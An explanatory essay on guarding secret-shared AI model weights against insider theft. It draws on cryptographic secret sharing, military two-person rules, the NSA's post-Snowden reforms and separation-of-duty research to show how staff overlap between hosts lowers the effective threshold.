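# Separate custodians, separation of duties and key ceremonies as safeguards for divided model weights

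## Why dividing model weights among hosts depends on who their staff are

The weights of an AI model are the numbers it learns in training, which determine how it responds to any input. Anyone who copies them can run the model. One way to make copying harder is to divide the weights mathematically into shares and store each share with a different organisation, so that no single organisation holds anything usable. Armed forces, payment firms, election authorities and the operators of the internet's root key have long had rules about who may have access to each part of a secret. Such rules also matter for divided weights, because one person with access to several shares can undo the division.

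### What a thief of weights gains

The American research organisation RAND (2024) gave the weights priority over an AI company's other secrets because they embody everything that makes training expensive: computing power, data and accumulated improvements in method. Its report cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both 2023 models. A thief avoids these costs but still needs the model's architecture, which may be recoverable from the weights, and some computing power to run it, which RAND estimated at under half a cent per thousand tokens (words or parts of words). RAND also counted one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its day leaked irreversibly.

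The theft of a model's weights does more than commercial harm. A company that runs its model on its own servers can refuse requests, watch for misuse and ban accounts. In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, calls such safeguards "effectively meaningless" for models whose makers publish the weights, since users can bypass them. Anyone running a stolen copy can bypass them too.

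The weights run to terabytes, which helps the defender because a transfer that large is easier to notice. But customers expect answers at any hour, so the weights have to stay online, whereas a key can be kept in a safe between uses.

### Splitting a number

A weight with the value 42 can be divided into three shares, one each for hosts A, B and C. (Real weights are mostly fractions, which software first scales to whole numbers.) The arithmetic uses only the numbers from 0 to 100 and wraps round after 100, as a clock does after 12, so 101 counts as 0. The first two shares are random, say 71 and 58, and the third makes the total 42. It must be 14, because 71 + 58 + 14 = 143, and 143 − 101 = 42.

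If A and B combine their shares, they get 129, or 28 after wrapping. C's share could be anything from 0 to 100, and each value gives a different secret, all equally likely. A and B therefore learn nothing about the secret, however much computing power they have. Cryptographers call this additive sharing. Its weakness is that it needs every share, so the secret is lost if C's disks fail.

*How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) relies on the fact that two points fix a straight line and one point does not. To share the secret 42, a line starts at height 42 and rises by a random amount per step, say 17. Hosts A, B and C receive its heights at positions 1, 2 and 3, which are 59, 76 and 93. A and C together can work out that the line rises 34 in two steps, or 17 per step, and subtract 17 from 59 to get 42. A alone cannot find the secret, because for every candidate secret there is exactly one slope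 that leads to 59. In this 2-of-3 threshold scheme, any two shares rebuild the secret, so one host can fail without loss. For a general threshold of t, the line becomes a curve (a polynomial of degree t − 1 with random coefficients). Any t points fix the curve, while t − 1 points leave every value of the secret equally likely.

Shamir recalls a textbook problem in which any six of eleven scientists, but no five, must be able to open a cabinet. With padlocks, this takes 462 locks and 252 keys per scientist. With Shamir's method, each scientist carries one share no bigger than the secret. The holders can also replace their shares with new ones from a new random curve that starts from the same secret, after which old shares no longer combine with new ones. For hosts of model weights, this would reduce the risk from an employee who copies a share at one host and later takes a job at another,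 provided the hosts refresh their shares in between.

### Running a model on shares

Divided weights are easier to protect in storage than in use. If the hosts rebuilt the weights each time the model answered a question, a thief would only need to wait until then to steal them. Secure multi-party computation avoids this by letting the hosts run the model while each works only on its own shares.

The owner splits every weight among the hosts, and the user's device splits the prompt in the same way. The computation is then mostly multiplication and addition. The hosts can add without exchanging any messages. If a second secret, 10, is split among the three hosts as 90, 5 and 16, each host adds its two shares, giving 60, 63 and 30. These sum to 153, or 52 after wrapping, which is 42 + 10.

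Multiplying is harder, because the product of a weight w and an input x mixes A's share of one with B's share of the other. A standard trick uses random numbers prepared in advance. The hosts already hold shares of two random numbers, a and b, and of their product ab. They reveal to one another the differences w − a and x − b, which betray nothing because a and b are random and stay hidden. Then

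w·x = ab + (w − a)·b + (x − b)·a + (w − a)·(x − b),

and each host can work out its share of the right-hand side alone. The price is a round of messages. As Liu, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Networks for High-Performance Distributed Trust*, explain, that round must finish before the next step can use the result, so a long chain of multiplications means a long chain of waits. Between the multiplications a language model also applies functions that are neither sums nor products, and these take several rounds each. At the end the hosts send their shares of the result to the user, whose device combines them. The whole procedure then starts again for the next token.

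*A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (Das, Azad and Saxena, 2026) covers 62 systems for running language models and related models under cryptographic protection. Since 2024, the largest model run under conventional protection has had 13 billion parameters (roughly, weights), while public models have passed a trillion. That figure excludes a few larger runs that made structural compromises, such as a 70-billion-parameter model under partial encryption.

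The time per token is the more telling figure. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *From Models to Services*, give about five minutes per token for a three-party run of a 7-billion-parameter model. Das and colleagues start from a lower figure for three parties, 164 seconds, which leaves out the time to process the prompt, and project it to larger models:

| Model size | Time per token, three hosts | Data exchanged per token |
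|---|---|---|
| 7 billion (measured) | 164 seconds | 2.1 GB |
| 70 billion (projected) | about 27 minutes | about 21 GB |
| 405 billion (projected) | about 2.6 hours | about 119 GB |

An unprotected 70-billion-parameter model needs some tens of milliseconds. The projections scale linearly with the number of parameters. Nobody has checked them by running such a model, but an error of a factor of two or three would hardly matter here. They also start from a measurement on a fast local network, which organisations in different cities would not have. 55 of the 62 systems assume that hosts follow the protocol and only try to learn from what they see. Protection against a host that tampers with the computation adds more overhead.

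Two ways to speed up the computation affect which staff must be kept apart. The fastest family in the comparison, at a projected 115 seconds per token for 70 billion parameters, uses two computing parties and a dealer that supplies them with prepared random material, about 1.4 terabytes per query. The dealer must not collude with either party, so its employees must be kept apart from theirs, even though it stores no share of the weights. The other way is to move the hosts closer together. Liu and colleagues estimate, optimistically by their own account, that replacing long-distance links with a fast local network and redesigning the software to suit could make the computation up to a thousand times faster. But hosts that share a building may also share technicians and guards, and much of that paper concerns how to keep neighbouring hosts under separate control.

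A design that needs less computation gives each participant a real piece of the model instead of a secret share. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to scramble the boundaries between pieces at short intervals, so that pieces copied at different times do not fit together. In tests on models of 0.5 and 1 billion parameters, a change every 30 seconds added only 3% to the response time. The guarantee is weaker, though, because pieces copied at the same moment still fit, so anyone with simultaneous access to all the participants could copy the whole model.

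### Collusion by companies and access by people

All of these schemes assume that fewer than t holders will ever pool their shares. Better mathematics cannot remove this non-collusion assumption. *Silent Guardians* (2026), which describes a two-server system for a simpler kind of machine-learning model, states formally that any two-server scheme of this type is private only as long as the servers do not collude, because together they can reconstruct the secret, though neither can alone.

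Designers usually defend the assumption that servers won't collude by pointing to the companies that run them. *P²RAG* (2026), a design for private document search, repeats reasons given by Microsoft researchers: collusion may be physically infeasible, too expensive, illegal or against the parties' business interests, and attackers who break into different systems separately may be unable to coordinate. *Pura* (2025), a face-recognition design that places its two servers with competing cloud providers, calls collusion between them "unrealistic" because each would give a competitor evidence of its own misconduct.

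Rival companies that each host a share of the weights may well be unlikely to collude, but they may both use the same maintenance contractor. Suppose one of the contractor's systems administrators looks after servers at both companies and can reach both shares. The administrator could copy the shares and add them together to recover the weights without either company knowing. "Collusion" is a misleading word for this, because it suggests an agreement and the administrator is acting alone. An outsider who steals or extorts the administrator's credentials could do the same with one break-in, instead of having to coordinate two.

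Shamir's paper describes a company whose cheques need three shares of a signing key. Each executive's card holds one share, so a dishonest executive needs two accomplices. The company can also deliberately give its president three shares, which lets the president sign alone. The threshold is a number of shares, and it equals a number of people only if somebody ensures that each person can reach no more than one share. Security depends on the effective threshold, the smallest number of people whose combined access yields enough shares. An administrator with access at two hosts lowers it, even if nobody intended to give one person two shares.

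Dauterman, Fang and colleagues (2022) write in *Reflections on trusting distributed trust* that many academic works "simply assume the existence of multiple non-colluding servers". In their example of this assumption failing, a developer rents machines from several cloud providers and places one share on each. The providers are separate companies, but the developer administers all the machines, so anyone who takes over the developer's credentials can recover every secret. The paper also describes specialist firms that run ledger nodes as a service. One such firm may operate a significant fraction of a ledger's nodes, even when the ledger has dozens. *Pirateship* (2026), a ledger design, accordingly treats machines with the same operators, hardware or location as likely to fail together.

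Liu and colleagues warn that if both parties rent machines in the same cloud data centre, a malicious employee of the cloud company, who works for neither party, could read both parties' memory and defeat the cryptography entirely. In *Flock*, Kaviani, Tan and colleagues (2024) therefore want each share in its own "trust domain", which they define as a distinct organisation under separate control, and they note that different cloud providers have different administrators. This helps, but separate legal entities can still share a contractor or a part-time engineer, or have a former employee whose old login still works.

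### Three rules about people

Security staff use several rules to limit what one insider can do, and the rules are easy to confuse because each involves more than one person.

Under a two-person rule, which applies at a single site, nobody may open the cabinet or log in to the machine that holds the share unless a second authorised person is present. This stops an administrator acting alone, but not two people from the same contractor who are on duty together at host A this week and at host B the next.

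Separation of duties applies inside one organisation. One employee asks for access to the share, another approves the request, and neither may do the other's job. Yet the person who approves requests at host A could also approve them at host B without breaking either host's rule. Two servers run by two departments of one company don't count as separate hosts either, because the departments answer to the same management and often to the same IT administrators. *Samplable Anonymous Aggregation for Private Federated Data Analysis* (2023), which describes a design for collecting statistics through two servers, says this arrangement removes a single point of vulnerability and makes a breach easier to detect, but that having different entities run the servers is significantly stronger.

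Having separate custodians means that nobody who can reach host A's share of the weights can also reach host B's, whatever their role and whoever employs them. Unlike a two-person rule or separation of duties, this rule forbids overlap between hosts, and it is the hardest of the three to check. Host A can enforce the other two with its own guards and records, but its staff list doesn't show who works at B. Someone has to see both lists, including the contractors and cloud technicians.

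Keeping the hosts' staffs separate does not replace the other two rules, since a lone administrator at each host could still copy that host's share. If two shares are enough to reconstruct the weights and every host has a two-person rule, a theft takes four insiders when the hosts have no staff in common, but only two when the same pair can serve at two of the hosts.

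## Two-person rules for nuclear weapons and military cipher keys

The US Air Force publishes its rules for preventing anyone from being alone with a nuclear weapon. The rules require much more than the presence of two people, and much of the detail concerns who may count as the second person. The American military guards its cipher keys in a similar way. After 2013 the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's own, tried to introduce a two-person rule in its data centres. Of these three cases, the NSA's is the closest to that of a company hosting model weights, because its secrets were also stored on servers that administrators had to maintain.

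### Who counts as the second person

The current rules are in the Department of the Air Force's *Air Force Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2020), amended in 2022. ("Surety" is the military's word for safety, security and control together.) The U.S. Air Force (2024) still relies on these rules in its safety rules for long-term weapons storage. The rules centre on no-lone zones, which an older edition, the U.S. Air Force's *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013), defined as places where at least two authorised people must be present during any task.

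Two people in the zone count as a team only if the commander has authorised each of them. A supervisor must also confirm that each one holds a reliability certificate, has passed the training, has orders to do this particular task and knows its safety requirements. Each must be able to "promptly detect an incorrect act or unauthorized procedure".

This last condition makes the second person an effective check. Air Force crews must carry out safety-critical steps exactly as the manual gives them, so a trained partner knows what the other person should do next and can object if they do something else. An untrained partner would notice only that someone was working. Similarly, at a company that stores a share of an AI model's weights, a security guard who sits beside an administrator but cannot understand the commands on the screen would meet a requirement for two people without being able to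 catch an improper command.

Staff take a course before they start nuclear duties and again every 15 months, and each time they must score at least 80% on a closed-book test of at least 20 questions. Anyone who fails must take remedial training and pass a different test before performing nuclear duties.

The reliability certificate comes from a screening programme that, according to the Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon System Safety Program Manual* (2014), covers people who handle nuclear weapons, have access to them or control other people's access. The department evaluates these people continually, even after they receive the certificate. Two people who hold only interim certificates may not form a team.

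The Air Force also bars whoever controls entry to a no-lone zone from serving as the second person for somebody inside it. A specialist without the required qualifications may enter only under the escort of a full two-person team, so a job for one outside contractor occupies three people. Both escorts must be able to recognise when the visitor does something wrong.

At allied bases that hold American weapons, a foreign national may be one member of a two-person team if the host country runs an equivalent reliability programme. The two members then answer to different governments, while most pairs share an employer and a commander.

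### When one person may be alone

The Air Force requires staff to report a violation whenever a lone person in a no-lone zone could have tampered with a weapon, whether or not they did. Losing sight of a colleague is not in itself a violation. When more than two people are keeping watch, one may use a lavatory inside the zone if it gives no access to the weapon and the others know where that person is and why. A team member may also go briefly out of sight where constant observation would be unsafe or physically impossible.

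A unit may set the two-person rule aside if the safety rules for its weapon system allow this, or in an emergency that immediately threatens people or the weapon. War exercises do not count as emergencies. During maintenance at a missile launch control centre, one qualified person may watch the door alone once crews have removed every critical component, as long as two combination locks secure the entrance and nobody knows both combinations. If the person at the door knows one of them, the maintenance team must also fix a numbered seal to the door, and must check the number with someone off site when they apply the seal and again when they break it. The people who keep the stock of seals may not install them.

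The Air Force now claims less for the two-person concept than it once did. In 2013 it described the concept as a way to "make sure that a lone individual cannot perform an incorrect act". It now describes it as a way to "minimize and detect opportunities" for such an act. The new wording is consistent with the Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2013), the directive above the Air Force's rules. That directive defines "prevent" as making an event less likely, with no absolute assurance.

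### Two locks for cipher keys

A cipher machine scrambles messages according to a key, and anyone with the same kind of machine and the same key can read them. Unlike a bomb, a key can be copied and put back, so an inventory won't reveal the theft. Model weights have the same weakness. A thief needs only a short time alone with the material, so a protective rule has to cover every moment of handling as well as storage.

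*Two-Person Integrity*, part of a training text for US Navy radio operators, requires two authorised people to be present the whole time anyone handles cipher keys. The containers that store the keys have two combination locks, and the cipher equipment has two locking devices and a physical barrier. No one may hold both combinations or both keys to the locks, and no one may have sole possession of the cipher keys. The Navy protects the maintenance manuals for the equipment in the same way.

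The two locks protect the whole cipher key, so when two people open them together, each can see all of it. Two-person integrity therefore depends on the pair watching each other after the safe is open. Secret sharing does not depend on this, because each person holds only a mathematical share of the key.

Former Navy staff associate the two-person rule with John Walker, a communications specialist who sold cipher material to the Soviet Union. The FBI arrested him in May 1985, along with his son, his brother and his friend Jerry Whitworth. The CIA's *Ultra and the Walker Case* describes Walker and Whitworth as the main members of the group, both with access to cipher material through their Navy work. Walker had been selling it since at least 1967. The Los Angeles Times (1985) reported that the two men had access to the encoding machines as well as their keys. Defence secretary Caspar Weinberger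 concluded that the Soviet Union had made significant gains in naval warfare because of Walker, according to USNI News (2014).

The Navy already had a two-person rule before the case. The Christian Science Monitor's *US assesses and reacts to Soviet spy damage* reported that, in the weeks after the arrests, the Navy ordered commanders to strictly enforce an "existing rule" that two people be present when secret documents are destroyed. Nearly 900,000 of the roughly one million people in the Department of the Navy then held security clearances, and the Navy planned eventually to halve that number.

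Weinberger also set up the Commission to Review DOD Security Policy and Practices, which reported that November. *Keeping the Nation's Secrets* (1985) recommended that nobody work alone where Top Secret material is used or stored, though heads of defence agencies and services could grant waivers. It noted that the military formally monitored trustworthiness only among people with access to nuclear weapons, and had no special eligibility criteria for those who handled cipher material. It proposed a "crypto-access" programme to fill the gap. The commission avoided basing any recommendation on the pending prosecutions, but said that many of its recommendations addressed weaknesses apparent from espionage cases.

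The evidence that Walker's arrest led to the wider rule for keys is a personal recollection. In a reader's comment on Schneier on Security (2005), a retired Navy cryptologist who signs himself Boyd writes that cipher material required two-person control after the arrest. By then, most safes for the material were a safe within a safe. His superiors divided everyone into two groups, one that knew the outer combination and one that knew the inner, and somebody from each group had to be available at all times. He calls the result "a scheduling nightmare". If three people know each combination, only nine of the 15 possible pairs among the six can open the safe. On this evidence, the Walker case led the Navy to extend and tighten a practice it already had.

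Two-person integrity would have made Walker's work harder, because he could not have copied keys alone. But his ring had two members with the right training and clearances. If a duty roster had put Walker and Whitworth on the same shift with one combination each, they could have copied the keys while following the rule.

### Separating people by what they know

Since late 2013 the Department of Defense has barred people with "Sigma 14" access, however reliable, from two-person teams that can reach a nuclear weapon. Sigma 14 is a Department of Energy category for information about how vulnerable a weapon is to deliberate, unauthorised detonation, including ways someone might bypass its safeguards.

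The department's directive gives no reason for the ban, but one follows from the requirement that each member of a team be able to recognise a wrong act by the other. Somebody who has studied a weapon's weaknesses might do something wrong that an ordinary colleague would not recognise, and the pair would then offer little more protection than one person. The ban separates the people who know the weaknesses from the people who can touch the weapon, even though neither group holds a key or combination that belongs to the other.

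Enforcing the ban requires cooperation between departments, because the Department of Energy controls the information while military units make up the teams. A squadron commander cannot know what an airman read in an earlier post. An assistant secretary of defense must therefore notify the armed services whenever defence personnel receive Sigma 14 access. Each service must have a system that tracks these people and records a limit on their assignments. The Department of the Air Force includes the ban in its own team rules, which also exclude people with a separate assignment code, "M". The rules refer to the department's instruction on studies of unauthorised launch for the details of that code.

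Of all the rules here, this one comes closest to requiring separate custodians, because it forbids anyone from belonging to both of two groups, an overlap that no single unit could detect. It also takes past membership into account, because people who leave a group keep what they learned there, even if they hand back their keys. Hosts of model weights can refresh their shares when an administrator moves from one host to another, but the Department of Defense has to keep track of the person.

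The ban also benefits from a single government above both departments that can order one to notify the other. Competing companies that each hold a share have no common superior, so they would have to set up a notification channel by contract or accept one from a regulator.

### System administrators at the National Security Agency

Between August 2012 and May 2013 Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor in Hawaii, copied classified and sensitive documents, about 1.5 million of them by the agency's auditors' estimate. In June 2013 the NSA began drawing up 40 measures against insider threats, called Secure-the-Net. One of them required two people for access to data centres and machine rooms. The agency's director wanted all 40 finished by June 2015, and that month the NSA told Congress's intelligence committees that it had completed 34.

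The Department of Defense Inspector General produced *NSA Should Take Additional Steps in Its Privileged Access-Related Secure-the-Net Initiatives* (2016) after Congress asked for an independent check. The report was secret until June 2017, when a freedom-of-information request led to the release of a redacted version (Government Executive, 2017). The auditors chose seven measures they thought carried the highest risk and visited four sites, in Washington, Texas, Utah and North Carolina.

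| Measure | Finding in 2016 |
|---|---|
| New system of administrator roles, in tiers | Implemented |
| Count of system administrators | Implemented |
| Two people for access to data centres and machine rooms | Partly implemented |
| Two-stage authentication for administrators | Partly implemented |
| Technology to monitor privileged users | Not effectively implemented |
| Fewer privileged users | Not effectively implemented |
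| Fewer people with authority to move data on removable media | Not effectively implemented |

The two-person measure applied to the room, while the NSA relied on two-stage authentication for what administrators did at a keyboard. Two-stage authentication requires two separate proofs of identity from one person, so it is not a two-person rule. It makes it harder for an outsider to pose as an administrator, but it does not stop a real administrator from copying files.

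The control was incomplete even in the rooms. The Department of Defense Inspector General found that the NSA followed consistent procedures when it authorised people to enter, but the agency had no guidance on managing keys. The auditors saw unlocked server racks at three of the four sites and judged that the agency did not sufficiently oversee people and equipment inside. Two people who enter together and then go to different aisles are each alone with the servers there. Locked racks would have limited what either could reach, provided the agency controlled who held the keys.

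A more basic problem was that, before the reforms, the NSA did not know how many people across the agency had privileged access, meaning more than a user needs for normal work. Officials had kept the figures by hand in a spreadsheet, which they no longer had when the auditors asked for it. A similar list of the people who could move data on removable media had become corrupted in the months before the leak. The NSA withdrew privileged access from some users and made them reapply, but the number of privileged users then rose steadily. FCW's *Watchdog* (2017) reported that the agency had culled its system administrators. The auditors confirmed only that the NSA had removed privileges from people who did not need them. They rejected the claim of an overall reduction because the agency could not document its starting number.

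The NSA agreed with every recommendation but called its progress "a good news story" and said the urgency after the leak had forced it to act before it could plan. The auditors accepted that the situation had been urgent but faulted the agency for having no strategy to measure its progress against. As a result, it reported some measures as complete when they were only partly in place.

The audit is ten years old and describes one agency, whose practice may have improved since. But it is relevant to divided model weights, because keeping two hosts' staffs apart requires an accurate list from each host. The NSA struggled to produce such a list for itself, even soon after one of the largest leaks in its history and with orders from its director to fix the problem.

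### Two people who agree, and one pair at two sites

A two-person rule works well against someone acting alone and against an honest mistake. The second person needs only competence and attention to catch a mistake, but to stop a deliberate act they must also be unwilling to join in, which no rota can guarantee. The Air Force certifies its people's reliability individually, yet colleagues may still break rules together, as missile officers did in the 2014 test-cheating scandal. Walker found all his accomplices among his family and friends. People who work as a pair for years may come to trust each other as family and friends do, so a fixed pair could become a weaker check.

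Both members of a pair may also obey the same order, because the same commander usually authorises both. This is deliberate for nuclear weapons, since the Department of Defense wants to prevent launches unless competent authority directs them. The directors of a company that hosts a share of the weights could likewise order two administrators to copy it, and the company's two-person rule would not prevent this.

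The Air Force's conditions for a team do not prevent the same two people from serving at two bases. This matters a great deal for shares of model weights but hardly at all for nuclear weapons, because each weapon is dangerous by itself and access to a second does not make the first easier to misuse. The hosts of the shares could not detect the problem from their own records, since each host's log would list two authorised people at every visit.

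Hosts could close this gap by dividing people between shares as the Navy divided its two groups between locks. In Boyd's account, each person was assigned to either the outer lock or the inner lock, regardless of who their partner was on duty. Similarly, anyone cleared for host A's share would have no access to host B's, whatever the rota. Someone outside both hosts would need to keep the record of who is assigned to which share, as the armed services do for people with Sigma 14 access.

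## Separation of duties in organisations and access-control systems

An employee who can both order goods and pay for them could pay for an order that never existed. Companies prevent this by giving the two jobs to different people. This rule, like the Navy's practice of assigning each person to one of two locks, limits the powers one person may combine. Computer scientists have worked out how to state such rules exactly and check them against records of who can do what. The same methods can be used to find the smallest number of people who could together steal divided model weights.

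### Ordering, checking and paying

Clark and Wilson's 1987 paper on commercial computer security divides a purchase into four steps. *On Mutually-Exclusive Roles and Separation of Duty*, by Li, Tripunitara and Bizri, uses this as its main example. The first step is to order the goods and record the order, the second is to check the invoice against the order, the third is to confirm that the goods have arrived and match the invoice, and the fourth is to authorise the payment. Requiring a different person for each step may be too strict for a small office. Li and colleagues suggest requiring at least three people across the four steps, with different people ordering the goods and authorising the payment.

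Clark and Wilson argued for the separation because a computer cannot verify that a delivery has reached the warehouse. It can only compare the reports people enter, and the comparison is more useful when the reports come from different people. Separation helps less against the theft of weights, because copying a share leaves nothing missing, whereas a false order may be discovered when somebody looks for the goods.

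Li and colleagues trace the idea in the computer security literature to a 1975 paper by Saltzer and Schroeder, who called it "separation of privilege" and credited Roger Needham with observing in 1973 that a lock with two keys is more robust than a lock with one. As long as different people hold the two keys, no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to open the lock.

### Static, dynamic and history-based separation

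Under static separation, a company decides in advance who may do what. If Alice may place orders, she may not authorise payments, even for orders someone else placed.

Under dynamic separation, Alice may do either job but not both for the same order. She can order printers on Monday and authorise payment for Bob's paper on Tuesday, but the system blocks her from paying for the printers, so it has to record who did what on each order. Nash and Poland described a dynamic policy used in commerce that mechanisms built to the American government's criteria for trusted computers could not enforce on their own.

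Static separation needs no such record, but it can fail when people change jobs. In an example from Li and colleagues, Bob places an order, then loses the permission to order and gains the permission to pay. He can now pay for his own order, although he never held both permissions at once. An administrator can get around a static rule in the same way by copying a share at host A and then taking a job at host B. Li and colleagues suggest that the company clear all open orders before changing Bob's permissions, or keep a history of them. Hosts of model weights can refresh their shares, which is the equivalent of clearing open orders.

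The American standard for role-based access control, in which people get permissions through their job roles, uses "dynamic" in a weaker sense, for a rule against using two conflicting roles in one session. Li and colleagues point out that a user can log out, log in again under the other role and finish the job alone. A rule against being logged in to two hosts at the same time would fail to protect weights for the same reason, because one person could log in to the hosts one after the other.

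Under history-based separation, what a person may access depends on everything they have accessed so far. *The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (Brewer and Nash, 1989) formalised a rule for market analysts, who may not advise a company if they have inside knowledge of its competitor. A new analyst may open any company's file. Once she has opened one oil company's file, the system still lets her open a bank's file but not another oil company's. In Britain, the Stock Exchange's requirements for Chinese Walls had the force of law.

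This rule fits divided weights well if the shares of one model are treated as competing companies. Each person may then access at most one share, so an administrator who has worked at host A cannot move to host B, even if she left host A long ago. Brewer and Nash prove that the minimum number of people equals the number of companies in the largest group of competitors, so three hosts need at least three people. They also warn that the minimum may not be enough. If five analysts each cover a different car maker but all choose Oil Company A, none of them may open Oil Company B's file. Hosts could run out of specialists in the same way. If every engineer who can repair a certain machine has already worked at host A, none of them may repair it at host B until the hosts refresh their shares.

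Brewer and Nash also address leaks through a third party's files. Suppose one analyst can read the files of Oil Company A and a bank, while another can read those of Oil Company B and the same bank. If the first analyst copies oil data into the bank's file, the second can read it there, though neither has broken the rule on access. Brewer and Nash therefore forbid people to write to one company's file if they can read another company's confidential data. A backup or monitoring service used by two hosts could leak data in the same way. Even if the hosts have no staff in common, an administrator at host B could read a copy of host A's share of the weights that someone had left there. Brewer and Nash let information move freely once someone has disguised which company it concerns. Hosts could similarly pool fault reports that contain no part of a share.

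A computer can enforce a rule based on past access only if it has recorded that access. Brewer and Nash's model uses one table with a row for every person and a column for every file. Hosts of weights would likewise need to share one table.

### The American government's controls

Many organisations take their security rules from *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), a catalogue by the American standards body NIST. It covers separation of duties in control AC-5 and two-person approval in AC-3(2). NIST's August 2025 release changed neither.

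AC-5 requires an organisation to identify the duties it will separate and to set access permissions accordingly. STIG Viewer's *NIST 800-53 Rev 5*, an online copy of the catalogue, assigns the control to systems of moderate and high impact. NIST gives examples of duties to separate, which the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 AC-5* reproduces. One is that the security staff who administer access should not also administer the audit records. An administrator who can do both could give herself access to a share of the weights, copy it and delete the evidence.

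NIST also notes that violations can span several systems, and tells organisations to consider all their systems together when they set the policy. Such a policy would catch an employee who orders goods in one program and pays for them in another. But each organisation applies the control only to itself. Payment firms have more specific rules for the custodians of their keys.

AC-3(2), which NIST calls dual authorization, requires two authorised people to approve commands chosen by the organisation before the system carries them out. The NSA's two-person measure had no such check on commands. NIST suggests rotating the duty among staff to reduce the risk of collusion. This is good advice for hosts of shares as long as each host rotates the duty only among its own staff, because an administrator who moved from host A to host B would get access to a second share.

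NIST also tells organisations to consider the risk of requiring two approvals where public safety depends on an immediate response. A host could reduce this risk by letting one person shut down the service while requiring two people to approve any command that can read or export a share. One person is enough for a shutdown because stopping a machine reveals nothing about the weights.

Under the catalogue, organisations should also change shared passwords when someone leaves the group that uses them. NIST warns that withdrawing someone's permission to open a file may not take effect until they next try to open it. An administrator who has just moved from host A could therefore still have A's share open.

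### Why checking a separation policy can be hard

A policy may look sound for every employee separately and still fail for a group. Li and colleagues give an example with three employees, who get their permissions from the departments they work in:

| Employee | Departments | Permitted steps |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | Warehouse, finance | Confirm delivery, authorise payment |
| Bob | Accounting, quality control | Check invoice, place order |
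| Carl | Engineering | Place order |

The policy requires at least three people to complete the four steps, but Alice and Bob can complete them all between them, even though nobody can both order and pay. One remedy is to bar anyone from working in more than one of the warehouse, accounting and finance departments, so that three of the four steps need three different people.

In general, a separation-of-duty policy names n permissions and a number k, and it holds if no group of k − 1 people has all n permissions between them. Li and colleagues prove that checking this is coNP-complete. Their proof relies on the set-covering problem, a standard hard problem of deciding whether a limited number of sets can together cover every item on a list. One can show that a policy fails by naming a group and adding up its permissions, but showing that it holds may require ruling out every possible group,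 and with every known method the work grows exponentially in the worst case.

The number of groups to check rises steeply with k, the number of people the policy requires. For 2,000 employees, a computer can check every individual and all of the roughly two million pairs almost at once. If the policy required 11 people, it would have to check about 3 × 10²⁶ groups of ten. Li and colleagues show that the time for a straightforward check grows exponentially only with k, and much more slowly with the numbers of employees and roles.

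The check is easier still for divided weights, because there are few shares. With three shares, anyone who has access to at least one has one of only seven combinations: A, B, C, AB, AC, BC or ABC. People with the same combination are interchangeable, so the check needs to include only one person for each combination, and the size of the workforce hardly affects its difficulty. Even ten shares give only 1,023 combinations.

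Companies often rely instead on pairs of roles that no one may hold together. A computer can quickly check whether staff comply, since it can check each person separately. But Li and colleagues prove that checking whether the forbidden pairs are enough to enforce the policy is also coNP-complete, even when the policy only says that no single person may hold every permission. If one role carries all the permissions, no list of forbidden pairs can enforce that policy. Two hosts might forbid anyone to be an administrator at both and overlook a "backup operator" role that can read both shares. They would do better to compute which shares each person can access, which is easy with so few shares.

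Tan, Davies and colleagues (2025) found that a related safety problem in a newer model, next-generation access control, is also coNP-complete under mild assumptions. Their algorithm does much better than trying every possibility, but realistic examples of mutually exclusive attributes came close to its worst case. The difficulty can therefore arise in practice, though it need not be a problem for the hosts of three or five shares who have a complete list of who has access.

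### Calculating the effective threshold

In a t-of-n scheme, let A_i be the set of shares that person i can reach. The effective threshold is the size of the smallest group whose sets together contain at least t different shares:

effective threshold = min { |G| : |⋃ A_i for i in G| ≥ t },

where G is a group of people and the bars mean "the number of members". When all the shares are needed, so that t = n, this is the test from Li and colleagues in another form: their policy holds for k people exactly when the effective threshold is at least k. When t is smaller than n, their test has to pass for every possible set of t shares.

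In a 3-of-3 scheme with hosts A, B and C, suppose Ana can reach only A's share, Ben only B's and Chloe only C's. No two of them have all three shares, so the effective threshold is 3. If Ana also maintains the servers at host B, she can reach B's share too. She and Chloe can then rebuild the weights without Ben, so the effective threshold falls to 2.

With a two-person rule at each host, nobody can reach a share alone, so the formula needs a small change. A group now obtains a host's share only if at least two of its members have access at that host. With no staff in common, a theft takes two people at each of three hosts, and the effective threshold is 6. The same reasoning covers partial overlap:

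| People with access at more than one host | One person can reach a share | Two people must be present |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 6 |
| One person, at A and B | 2 | 5 |
| The same two people, at A and B | 2 | 4 |
| The same two people, at all three | 1 | 2 |

Separate staffs without any two-person rule (3) do better than strict two-person rules with one pair serving every host (2). But if the pair serves only two of the hosts, the two-person rules do better (4). A company that can afford only one of the measures would need to know how much its staffs overlap before choosing.

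The result depends on what counts as being able to reach a share. Li and colleagues assume that holding one permission never implies holding another, which keeps the mathematics simple but is not true of administrators. Someone who manages accounts for all three hosts may have no access to any share but be able to grant it to herself, so her set should be {A, B, C}. If she can also create a second account and use it to approve her own request, software enforcing a two-person rule will count her as two people, and the effective threshold is 1. Each person's set should also include any shares they could have copied in an earlier job, unless the hosts have refreshed those shares since.

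Unrecorded access can lower the effective threshold but never raise it, so a threshold calculated from staff lists is an upper limit. It also does not measure how willing the people are to collude, and six people who all obey one director may be easier to recruit than three who have never met.

### Cover for absent staff

Hosts could keep the effective threshold high by giving access to as few people as possible, but then illness or a resignation could stop the work. Li and Tripunitara also worked with Wang on what they call resiliency policies, which require enough people to have access for work to continue when some staff are absent. This requirement can conflict with separation of duties, which limits what each person may access.

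Separation of duties makes it harder for a company to find a substitute when an employee is away. *Results in Workflow Resiliency* (2018) describes systems that attach permissions to the steps of a job and restrict who may perform each one. For example, a system may require an account clerk to prepare a budget and an account manager to review it, and it may bar the person who creates a payment from a later step. If the usual reviewer is away, the substitute must have the right qualification and must not have done a conflicting step, so each added restriction leaves fewer candidates.

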